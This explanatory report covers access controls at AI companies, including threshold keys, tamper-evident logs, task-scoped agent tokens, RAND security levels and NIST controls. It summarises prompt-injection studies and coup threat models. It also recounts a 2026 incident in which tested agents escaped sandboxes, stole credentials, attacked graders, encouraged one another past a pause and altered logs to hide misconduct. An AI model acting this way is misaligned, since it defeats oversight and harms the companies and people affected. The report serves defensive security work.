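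AI companies lack one safeguard that hospitals have, which is that patients have a personal interest in who has read their records. Norwegian patients have a legal right to see the access log, and Australians can ask for a text message whenever someone overrides the access controls on their records. Chatbot users could receive similar notices when an employee opens their conversations. Nobody outside the company has the same personal interest in who accesses model weights, so the company has to assign someone to ask who has accessed them.

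### Administrators, recovery accounts and executives

An administrator of the access system can bypass an approval rule without filing a request. They can add a friend to the list of approvers, extend the maximum duration, or switch off approval for one role for ten minutes. If they can reset passwords and register new security keys, they can also log in as one colleague to file a request and as another to approve it. Companies often leave resets to help desk staff without recognizing how much power this gives them.

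Administrators who run the storage servers, the backups or the machines that run the approval software may also be able to read or change files directly, and the software will have no record of it. A company that wants to know who can copy its model weights has to include them.

Requiring approval for changes to the rules works for routine changes. The approvers should come from outside the administrators' team, and the system should alert the approvers when anyone edits the list of who can approve. Such an edit should take effect after a delay, perhaps a day, so that someone has time to object.

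Recovery accounts are harder to control because they must work when the login system or the approval tool has failed. A company therefore can't require two approvals through that tool, but it can protect each account physically. For example, it might store a hardware key in one safe and the password in another, with different people able to open each. Any login should alert several people, and the company should replace the credentials after each use. It also needs to rehearse the recovery process so that it finds problems, such as an out-of-date password, before an emergency.

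An executive with no privileged role may still get what she wants by telling an administrator to do it. The approval is formally valid, but the approver's salary depends on the person asking. Telling staff to refuse improper orders is worth doing, though it puts most of the burden on the person with the least power.

A better rule would let executives order exceptions, but not in secret. Each order would be in writing, with an expiry date and a second executive's signature, and the system would automatically send a copy to a person or body the executive cannot dismiss alone, such as the board's audit committee. If the executive is a founder who controls the board, the copy would have to go to someone outside the company.

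*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal version for models that a company uses only internally. A written policy would set who may use such a model and under what conditions, with access tiered by need. A team would enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review, and a board would supervise decisions to deploy models internally. The board's power to restrain a chief executive would depend on who can appoint and remove its members.

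### Keys that no one person holds

Threshold cryptography requires several people to act together, and it enforces this rule with mathematics rather than software settings that an administrator can edit. The basic technique is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The company splits a key into shares held by different people. Any group with enough shares can recover the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

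A straight line is enough to implement a rule that requires any two of three people. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and each person receives one point on it.

| Shareholder | *x* | Share (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 13 |
| Third | 3 | 16 |

Any two points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 7. One point isn't enough, because a line through it can meet the axis anywhere. To require three people, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, requiring *k* people takes a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which ensures that fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing about the secret.

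In plain secret sharing, the shareholders combine their shares to rebuild the complete key on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep a copy. Threshold cryptography in the stricter sense avoids this by having each person's device use its share to do part of a calculation, such as signing an order or decrypting a file. The partial results are then combined, so the complete key never exists in one place.

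The company still has to choose how many people to require. The table assumes five shareholders, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable.

| Shareholders required | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 8% |
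| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

Requiring three of five shareholders is an attractive compromise. The corruption figures again rest on the shaky assumption that shareholders are independent. Five executives who all answer to the same founder, for example, are closer to one independent shareholder than to five. The last two figures therefore deserve little weight.

Threshold keys suit rare and serious actions, such as decrypting a backup of the weights, using a recovery account or changing who may approve requests. They are much less useful for a model in service, because its servers need the decrypted weights in memory all day and the key holders can't gather each time a server restarts. Anyone who can read that memory can bypass the key. Key holders can also approve a request without checking it, and if enough of them do, the action still goes ahead.

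### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

The audit trail needs similar protection, since the people best placed to misuse the access system are often the ones who run its logs. One common method is to include in each new entry a hash of the previous one, which is a short value computed from the text that changes if even a single character changes. If an administrator alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so the change is easy to detect.

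The chain alone doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole log, because he can alter an entry and recompute every fingerprint from that point on. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone he has no power over, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every hour, he can rewrite at most the past hour of entries without creating a mismatch. Sending the entries themselves is better, because a fingerprint can prove that someone changed the log but can't restore the original entries.

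An administrator could also switch logging off before acting. If the system writes a routine entry every minute, an alarm set for missing entries can detect this. Even a perfect log is useful only if someone reviews it, as the hospitals found.

### Whether tight access gives too much power to a few

Most access rules are designed to guard against junior or middle-ranking employees. However, in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to try to seize power using advanced AI, and that a small group, or even one person, could succeed.

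The argument in *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold power alone today. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Taking over a country has therefore always been subject to an informal segregation of duties. AI systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do the work of people whose refusal now matters.

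The report identifies three risk factors. Leaders could make a workforce of AI systems loyal only to themselves. Someone could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into a model. A few people could also gain exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup.

The conflict matrix separates training from evaluation, which makes it hard for one person to plant a secret loyalty in a model. It protects much less against a leader who can appoint everyone involved.

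Exclusive access is a harder problem, because the rules that protect weights and research are meant to restrict access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend progressively stricter compartments for research techniques, partly so that fewer people have complete knowledge. This makes theft harder, but it also means that fewer people could recognise that a project had acquired an alarming purpose, and the leadership would have chosen those people. Stix and colleagues worry about the same outcome, in which power accumulates inside an AI company without anyone outside detecting it, yet their proposed tiers would also reduce the number of people who can use the strongest models.

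Opening access to everyone has drawbacks too. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, argues that as comparable hacking abilities reach other companies and eventually open models, smaller groups will be able to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure. On that view, wide release would end a few insiders' monopoly on these abilities but also give them to many small outside groups.

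A company can resolve much of the conflict by treating copying a model, using it, and seeing what others use it for as separate kinds of access. Very few people need to copy the weights, and letting more people do so has little democratic value. Exclusive use is dangerous, so the company could give several independent groups, including its safety researchers and outside evaluators, the same capabilities as its leaders. Information about how the leaders use the model should be shared most widely. An outside body could receive a log of every large internal job and every exception to the normal safeguards without being able to run the model.

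Stix and colleagues suggest sharing information about internal models with selected staff and government agencies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state and military officials in their list of suspects, so an agency under the executive's control would be a poor choice as the only recipient. A legislature's auditors, or an evaluator in another country, would be harder for the same small group to capture.

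## How do these rules apply to AI agents and automated accounts?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and carries them out through other programs. Each action needs permission, and the source of that permission largely determines whether a company can put a time limit on the agent's access or separate its duties.

### Fixed keys, borrowed accounts and machine identities

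The simplest way to give a program permission is a fixed key, a long password that a developer stores with the program. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and it normally works until somebody replaces it. A fixed key is therefore a standing privilege, and people often forget that it exists.

A program can also use a person's credentials. For example, an engineer logs in, and an agent sends commands under her account. The logs then show her name for everything, so an investigator can't tell which actions were hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead prove who they are and whose authority they act under.

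An agent needs its own machine identity, with separate roles and log entries. The company can then disable the agent without locking out the engineer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that Google Cloud ties such identities to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief can't use the credential elsewhere.

OAuth is the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that developers who apply it to agents unchanged end up either reusing the user's token, so the agent acts through the user's account, or issuing broad fixed keys. OAuth permissions are also coarse. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a permission can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob.

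Giving an AI agent its own machine identity does not by itself limit its access. An agent whose account has permanent access to model weights is no safer than the service account in the earlier forty-engineer example, which added 720 hours of access a month.

### An agent that inherits an engineer's access

Suppose the engineer who looks after the model weights runs a coding agent under her own account and asks it to fix a failing test. The job requires two files, but the agent has all of her standing privileges. Just-in-time access also helps less than when she works alone. If she activates her permission to read the weights for two hours, the agent has it for as long as she does, and it can run hundreds of commands in the time she takes to make one copy.

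An agent can misuse this access without being malicious. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or bug report that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that follows the command uses the engineer's authority on behalf of the attacker, who has none. Security researchers have called this problem the "confused deputy" since 1988.

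*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how often this works. The researchers paired each of 100 ordinary requests with five injected commands, then tried the resulting 500 attacks on four models in each of two agent designs. On average, 90.55 per cent of the attacks succeeded against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79.05 per cent against agents that wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complex instructions. The researchers crafted these attacks carefully, and other tests described below found lower success rates, between about 9 and 46 per cent. Even a 9 per cent success rate is far too high for an account that can read model weights.

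A company that gives an AI tool standing access to valuable systems gives the same access to anyone who takes control of the tool. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the US think tank FDD submitted to NIST, argues without giving a count that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone allowed an agent to do something it should never have been able to do.

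### Access for a single task

Researchers have proposed giving an agent only the access its current task requires. For example, if the engineer wants an agent to copy model A to test machine B and check that it loads, the agent would get only the access needed to do that.

The company first gives the agent its own identity. In the design from *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), this is a token that identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The engineer, who has her own identity token, signs a delegation token that authorises the agent to act for her within stated limits and until a stated time. Before granting access, the storage service checks that the delegation refers to a real user and a real agent, and an investigator can later see both names.

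When the agent is ready to act, it requests a narrow token. In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), separate software that the model can't influence decides whether to grant it. Each token covers one type of action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent can get it only after checking the balance. The engineer's task would similarly need one token to read model A and another to write to machine B.

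The agent also has to state its purpose, but a misled agent can state an innocent one. AgentCap therefore checks where the important details of a request came from. A payment can go ahead if the user named the recipient, but the software refuses it if the recipient appears only in a document the agent read. The same check would stop an agent from copying weights to a machine whose address it found in a bug report.

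The tokens should expire when the task ends, but a time limit can only estimate when that will be. South notes that long tasks can outlive their tokens, so the company needs a safe way to renew them. It makes sense to cancel tokens as soon as the agent finishes and keep the time limit as a backup. Cancelling also has complications. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a second agent may keep working after the agent that delegated work to it has changed its plan, and that a message may still be waiting to go out after someone withdraws approval for it.

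Finally, a person must approve any action on a short list. Casper and Mindermann suggest requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, which at an AI company would include publishing a model or moving its weights. The list has to be short because, as South warns, people who get thousands of requests from agents will approve them by reflex. Approvers already miss a lot when the requests come from colleagues.

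Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and each handover is another chance for access to spread. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that current standards can record a chain of delegation but don't make each link narrower than the last. AgentCap does this with five conditions. If an agent holds a token for action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* uses, an expiry time *e* and *d* further handovers allowed, the token it passes on must satisfy

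*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

The second agent therefore gets permission for the same action on the same resource, with no more uses or time than the first agent had. Because *d* falls with each handover, a token that allows three handovers can pass through at most three more agents. Agents can still send each other messages, but these messages don't transfer permission.

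### Tests of task-limited access

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with an older and a newer OpenAI model.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
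| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced task completion more when nobody was attacking. GPT-5.4 completed about 7 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with AgentCap, a drop of 7.2 percentage points. On InjecAgent, the drop without an attack was 3.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, slightly smaller than the drop under attack. Most of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o either aimed only to make the model write something, which AgentCap doesn't control, or exploited a detail that the rules didn't protect.

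These are good results, but Suresh and Gao wrote the rules for AgentDojo after reading descriptions of the tasks, which a real company can't do for tasks that haven't come up yet. They also compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes the rules as each task begins. Progent stopped a similar share of attacks but completed only 59.6 per cent of tasks under attack, because its rules often blocked legitimate actions that the model hadn't anticipated. Neither system faced attackers who had studied its defences and adapted to them.

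In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested separately whether an attack misleads the model and whether the system then carries out the harmful request. Most tests combine the two. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios, ten times each. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's request after it had read the malicious text, then submitted the identical request with a broad token and with three kinds of narrow token. Depending on the model, 8.9 to 37.8 per cent of the requests ended in a harmful action with the broad token, compared with none with any of the narrow tokens.

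The requests were identical in every case, so the models were equally misled. They made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and with the broad token the system carried out 1,649 of them. Two of the narrow tokens had extra protection, such as a private key that a thief would also have to steal, but this made no difference to the number of harmful actions. After a refusal, the models found a safe next step between 54 and 100 per cent of the time. The main experiment didn't check whether they finished their tasks. In a small additional test on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and in none with a narrow one. The agents completed 5 of the attacked tasks with the broad token and 6 with the narrow one, which is too few to show much about whether narrow tokens make agents less able to finish their tasks.

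The design nearly guarantees zero harmful actions, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions for every scenario, and software that enforces a correct list will refuse everything else. A company has the harder problem of writing the list for thousands of tasks that nobody has seen before.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to automate that step by training a small language model to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions it needs. The 600 tasks came from a fictional company with six departments. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by its risk and measured how much total risk each method removed, compared with giving every agent all 15. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the risk. Also limiting them to the permissions predicted for each task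 raised this to 84.4 per cent.

The gap between those figures is a strong argument for setting permissions by task instead of by role. But in the final test, the system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, and none of the versions tested met that limit. The reduction in risk has to be judged alongside these failures, because a system that granted no permissions would have removed all the risk. An attacker who can alter the task description can also get the model to predict too many permissions.

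Some systems limit an agent's access without reducing the number of tasks it completes. According to *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), an agent protected by SEAgent completed as many tasks as one with no protection, while IsolateGPT, another protective system, reduced completion by up to 34 per cent.

Another option is to train an agent to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent. The share in which it exceeded its authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. If that rate held, an agent that did 1,000 tasks a day would still exceed its authority about eight times daily. Tu and Tu treat training as an addition to permission checks, not a replacement for them.

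### Conflicting permissions in one agent

An agent can hold conflicting permissions just as an employee can. If it can read a confidential database and also send data to outside websites, it can leak the database. *Bounded Agents* observes that existing tokens don't restrict which permitted operations an agent may combine.

Noyan wrote three rules against dangerous pairs of permissions of this kind. While the task-based limits were working, the rules added nothing, because the limits had already broken up every forbidden pair. When Noyan removed those limits to imitate a failure, the rules cut the weighted risk in three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but they also blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks they blocked, 56 would never have used both permissions. A dynamic rule, which blocks an agent only when it tries to use the second permission,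 should let those 56 through, though Noyan didn't test one.

AgentCap can also forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together, and its rules can contradict one another. In a customer-service example, Suresh and Gao's checking program found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because the permission to delete first required another permission and the rules forbade holding both. The program finds such mistakes before deployment, much as a SAT solver can find gaps in rules for people.

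AgentCap enforces forbidden combinations within a single session. Li and colleagues' objection to session rules for people also applies here, and two agents could each do half of a sensitive task. A company that uses agents to train or release models therefore needs item rules, which track who handled each piece of work. Those rules should treat all agents working for the same engineer on the same task as one party.

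### Keeping a model away from its own grader

The conflict matrix bars anyone who trains a model from grading it. If the model is an agent that can run commands, the company also has to block the model's access to the grading system.

An incident at OpenAI shows why these rules matter for AI agents. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and later into OpenAI's own research systems. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), OpenAI described two incidents on 19 July. In one, agents escaped their test environment and reached other connected systems. In the other, agents took login credentials belonging to OpenAI and interfered with its cloud systems. By the company's account, the agents were going after the automated tools that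 evaluate its models, but they did not affect the records those tools reviewed.

OpenAI is the source for what happened on 19 July, because the outside investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, covered only the earlier attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

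A check for conflicting roles would have found nothing wrong, since the agents broke in to get access and nobody had given them a grading role. Separating the grader from the model therefore requires separate machines and credentials that are unreachable from the test environment, as well as separate names in an access system. Short-lived credentials would have left the agents with less to steal, but an intruder who stays for days can often wait for someone to start a new session. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes activity against the company's internal networks from 13 to 19 July.

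Keeping the grading code secret is not enough either. OpenAI says that many of the agents already had the correct answers, but they had read a public version of the grading code and wrongly believed that OpenAI's version would check how they got those answers, so they kept attacking for days. Logs need the same separation as the grader, since Insurance Journal reports that some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of what they had done.

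### Whether two copies of a model count as two parties

Segregation of duties works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or want to break the same rule. An AI company could assign one copy of a model to write code, another to review it and another to deploy it, each with its own machine identity. This arrangement would pass every role check, but all three copies would have the same weights and could share the same flaws.

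If each reviewer has a probability *p* of missing a dangerous change, the chance that two reviewers both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The table uses a *p* of 10 per cent.

| Correlation between reviewers (*ρ*) | Chance that both miss the change |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

If two copies of a model always made the same mistakes, having one review the other's work would add nothing. Their mistakes usually won't match that closely, because models vary their answers at random and each copy may have read different material. But both learned from the same data, so when one copy doesn't recognise a flaw, the other will probably often miss it too. An attacker can also fool both with one input, because the code under review may contain the same hidden command that misled the copy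 that wrote it.

Giving each copy its own account is still worthwhile. Someone who steals the writing agent's token can't use it to approve the change, and a reviewing agent that has never seen a malicious web page isn't influenced by it. This separation provides some protection against credential theft, but much less against errors of judgement.

Copies can also cooperate when they are supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says agents adopted goals from one another and did not consistently distrust them. One agent recognised that its next step might be unauthorised and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. If a rule had required a second agent's approval, that message would have looked like approval.

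Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce shared errors but doesn't guarantee independence. Most of the agents in the attack ran one unreleased OpenAI model, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A model from another company might be more independent, if the developer is willing to show its code to a competitor.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review of small updates to already approved changes. This is a cautious use, because Claude assists with the review and the files are less sensitive. But a small update to an approved change is also a convenient place to hide something, and busy reviewers can start treating more changes as routine. If Claude also wrote the change, its review should not count as the second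 party's approval.

Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and warn that people may struggle to verify the resulting system. A company can test an AI reviewer by planting known flaws in code, much as it can test human approvers with false access requests. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 of 100 planted flaws. If their errors were independent, about one flaw would get past both. If nine get past both, the second reviewer has caught only one flaw that the first missed, and the company should add a person or a test that doesn't depend on a language model.

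## What do security benchmarks, standards and laws ask for?

The most specific rules on who may access an AI company's model weights come from a research report and are not binding. The laws that apply to AI companies cover access in much less detail. The two US state laws below mainly require a company to publish its own security plan and follow it.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five security levels after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

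| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its rules on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, using a few predefined roles; a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Relevant staff only, with hardware security keys; no weights on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No persistent access; caps on the number of people; several approvals for each full copy |
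| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware; a delay for review |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network; supervised access for everyone; no back-up route to the keys |

RAND says its security levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. The report covers only the theft of weights. It doesn't cover tampering, which is the harm that segregation of duties does most to prevent.

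Level 2 doesn't try to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Level 2's "relevant" staff include the whole development team. A company worried about its own employees therefore needs at least Level 3.

### What Level 3 requires

The rule closest to just-in-time access is that no one has persistent access. RAND gives two examples: reading code through a web page instead of keeping a local copy, and renewing permissions periodically. It doesn't say how often permissions must be renewed, so an engineer who renewed hers every January would arguably comply while holding a standing privilege all year. The first example may be more useful, because it addresses the copies people keep after their access expires. Xuechen Li allegedly took xAI's files from his own laptop.

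RAND calls for at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, which includes code that can reach the weights and code that affects the system's security. It considers it critical that nobody can get around this rule, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. xAI's review policy for Grok's prompt seems to have lacked that protection. It is unclear from RAND's wording whether the person who wrote the update counts as one of the two. If so, only one colleague has to approve it, so a company that adopts the rule should decide this explicitly.

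Security staff must also review sensitive actions before those actions go ahead, even if this causes a significant delay. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each request for a full copy of the weights, and their approval covers a fixed number of copies.

Level 3 also caps how many people may have each kind of access.

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | What they can do |
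|---|---|---|
| Output-limited | 100 | Run any code on the weights, but take out only a little data |
| Direct, on an isolated network | 50 | Work freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connection |
| Copying | 20 | Make further copies of the weights |

The forty engineers in the earlier example would fit under the first two caps, but only twenty people could be allowed to make copies. The engineer who copies weights to a test machine twice a month would have to be one of those twenty, and an executive would have to be involved in each of her 24 approvals a year. That is a lot of executive time for a routine task, so the company would probably do better to test the model where its weights already are.

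RAND developed its benchmarks by consulting experts repeatedly. It gives no calculation for the figures of 100, 50 and 20, so they are best read as informed judgements about the right order of magnitude.

### How output limits make up for the weakness of expiry

Expiry limits when someone can reach the weights, and an output limit restricts how much they can take in that time. RAND's example is a server that lets authorised users upload any code and data but returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. In the earlier example, an intruder with a two-hour session and a fast connection could take nine one-terabyte files. The same session on this server would yield at most 800 kilobytes.

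Even an intruder who took the maximum the output limit allows from the server every hour for a year would have only 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model. That is below the ceiling RAND suggests, about 1 per cent of the weights per year. The output limit therefore covers the main weakness of just-in-time access, which alone gives little protection against a spy who can wait months for a session.

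Output limits do nothing to protect small secrets. A research technique may fit on one page, and 400 kilobytes can hold a long book. Expiry and approval matter more for such secrets.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte and setting a firm limit, such as 50, on the number of accounts with a quota. However, a thief may not need the full file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If a one-terabyte model uses 16 bits per weight, these two reductions together would leave a thief needing only 62.5 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file.

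The table shows how long a thief would need if they used the full quota of every account they controlled.

| Accounts the thief controls | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 8 years | 10 months |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |

Personal quotas protect strongly against one dishonest researcher but much less against an intruder who controls the access system and can use everyone's account. A ceiling on the whole server is safer, because stealing more accounts doesn't raise it. RAND's example limits conflict for a one-terabyte model, since the overall ceiling of 1 per cent allows 10 gigabytes a year but a single researcher's quotas add up to 12. A company would have to choose its own figures and let the overall ceiling take priority.

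How well the limits work also depends on which programs can read the weights without being subject to them. RAND warns that a function that returns a single weight is enough to steal a model, because someone can run it repeatedly until they have every weight. Many tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so they don't satisfy any of RAND's options. Output limits may also become impractical if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities, because an entire model could then be only a few gigabytes.

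### How few people should have access?

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far companies should restrict access to model weights. Some said weights could not be secure unless a company drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were both ineffective and very disruptive. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view.

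They mostly agreed about Levels 1 and 2 and differed over details at Level 3. They disagreed more fundamentally about the top two levels. Opinions ranged from the view that Level 3 is enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Part of the dispute over numbers comes from treating all access as the same. RAND argues that safer interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, and a rough calculation supports this. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier examples, the chance of at least one corrupt member is 18 per cent in a group of 20 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. But a corrupt member of the larger group can take only a few gigabytes a year, while one of the 20 might be able to take the whole model. It makes sense to give the fewest people the most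 dangerous kind of access, even if 20 is not exactly the right number.

### RAND's levels for research techniques

RAND's second framework explicitly includes just-in-time access. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five more levels for protecting research techniques. A company applies these in addition to the appropriate level for its weights. Three measures at the third level limit access by time or task.

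- **Just-in-time privileged access.** Each grant to an administrator needs a specific reason and must end in every relevant system after a defined period.
- **Privilege bracketing.** People use elevated privileges only for a particular task, on particular systems, within a particular period.
- **Assembly at runtime.** This is the build method described earlier, in which the sensitive components are together only while a job needs them.

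The first measure covers administrative access to the systems that hold techniques, so it leaves out most of the researchers who read about them. Researchers' access depends on attributes such as project, location and device, and on a list of who may enter each compartment (a restricted area of knowledge). In Linwei Ding's case, a list that separated the two kinds of chip design might have helped more than just-in-time access.

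Segregation of duties becomes stricter at the fourth level, where nobody may access the most sensitive techniques alone. This level also includes mandatory holidays and rotation of duties, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, which resembles a Chinese Wall inside a single company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several fields.

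Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the third level achievable for a normal company because defence contractors already accept similar constraints. Their framework is descriptive, and they leave each company to decide which techniques are worth the cost.

### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is trying to turn RAND's fifth security level into a standard that AI companies could use. Its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that current best practices at leading AI companies do not reach that level. In their preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They thank security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

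The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to "custodian" of the weights. Vetting and monitoring become more intensive with each level. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and say companies may need official help.

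Dual authorisation, under which two authorised people must approve an action, partly makes up for the risk that vetting misses a well-prepared spy. The draft requires it for any operation on the weights, with at least one custodian taking part, and the company must enforce the rule with technology, such as a key split between people. Similarly, only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. A second person in the room can notice things an approval system can't detect, such as someone photographing a screen.

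The draft's access-control rules don't include just-in-time access, partly because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues say a company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The draft also reduces the need for just-in-time access by banning interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the weights. Engineers must submit code for testing and signing before it runs there, so an intruder who took over an engineer's account would find no open session to use.

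The draft treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specifically for that threat.

### NIST's controls and its unfinished AI versions

NIST's general catalogue of security controls is older and much more widely used than any of these frameworks. Three of its controls, AC-5, AC-6 and AC-3(2), deal directly with access.

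| Control | Operative duty | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | "Define system access authorizations to support separation of duties" | Which duties to separate |
| AC-6, least privilege | "Employ the principle of least privilege" | Which access each task needs |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | "Enforce dual authorization" | Which commands or actions need two people |

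The separation-of-duties control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it separates. According to the same source, least privilege covers both users and software acting for them, which would include AI agents. NIST includes both controls in its baselines for moderate-risk and high-risk systems, but neither baseline includes dual authorisation. For organisations that use dual authorisation, NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder and considering the risk of delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

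The protection depends on the right-hand column. An AI company could document a split between two minor duties, leave training and approval with the same person, and still have evidence to present for AC-5. An auditor would need something like the earlier conflict matrix to see what was missing.

Two additions to the account control in NIST's catalogue come close to just-in-time access. One automates the management of temporary and emergency accounts, and the other manages privileges dynamically. A company could combine these with least privilege (AC-6) to build a just-in-time system, but AC-6 alone allows an engineer to keep a permission all year if her job requires it.

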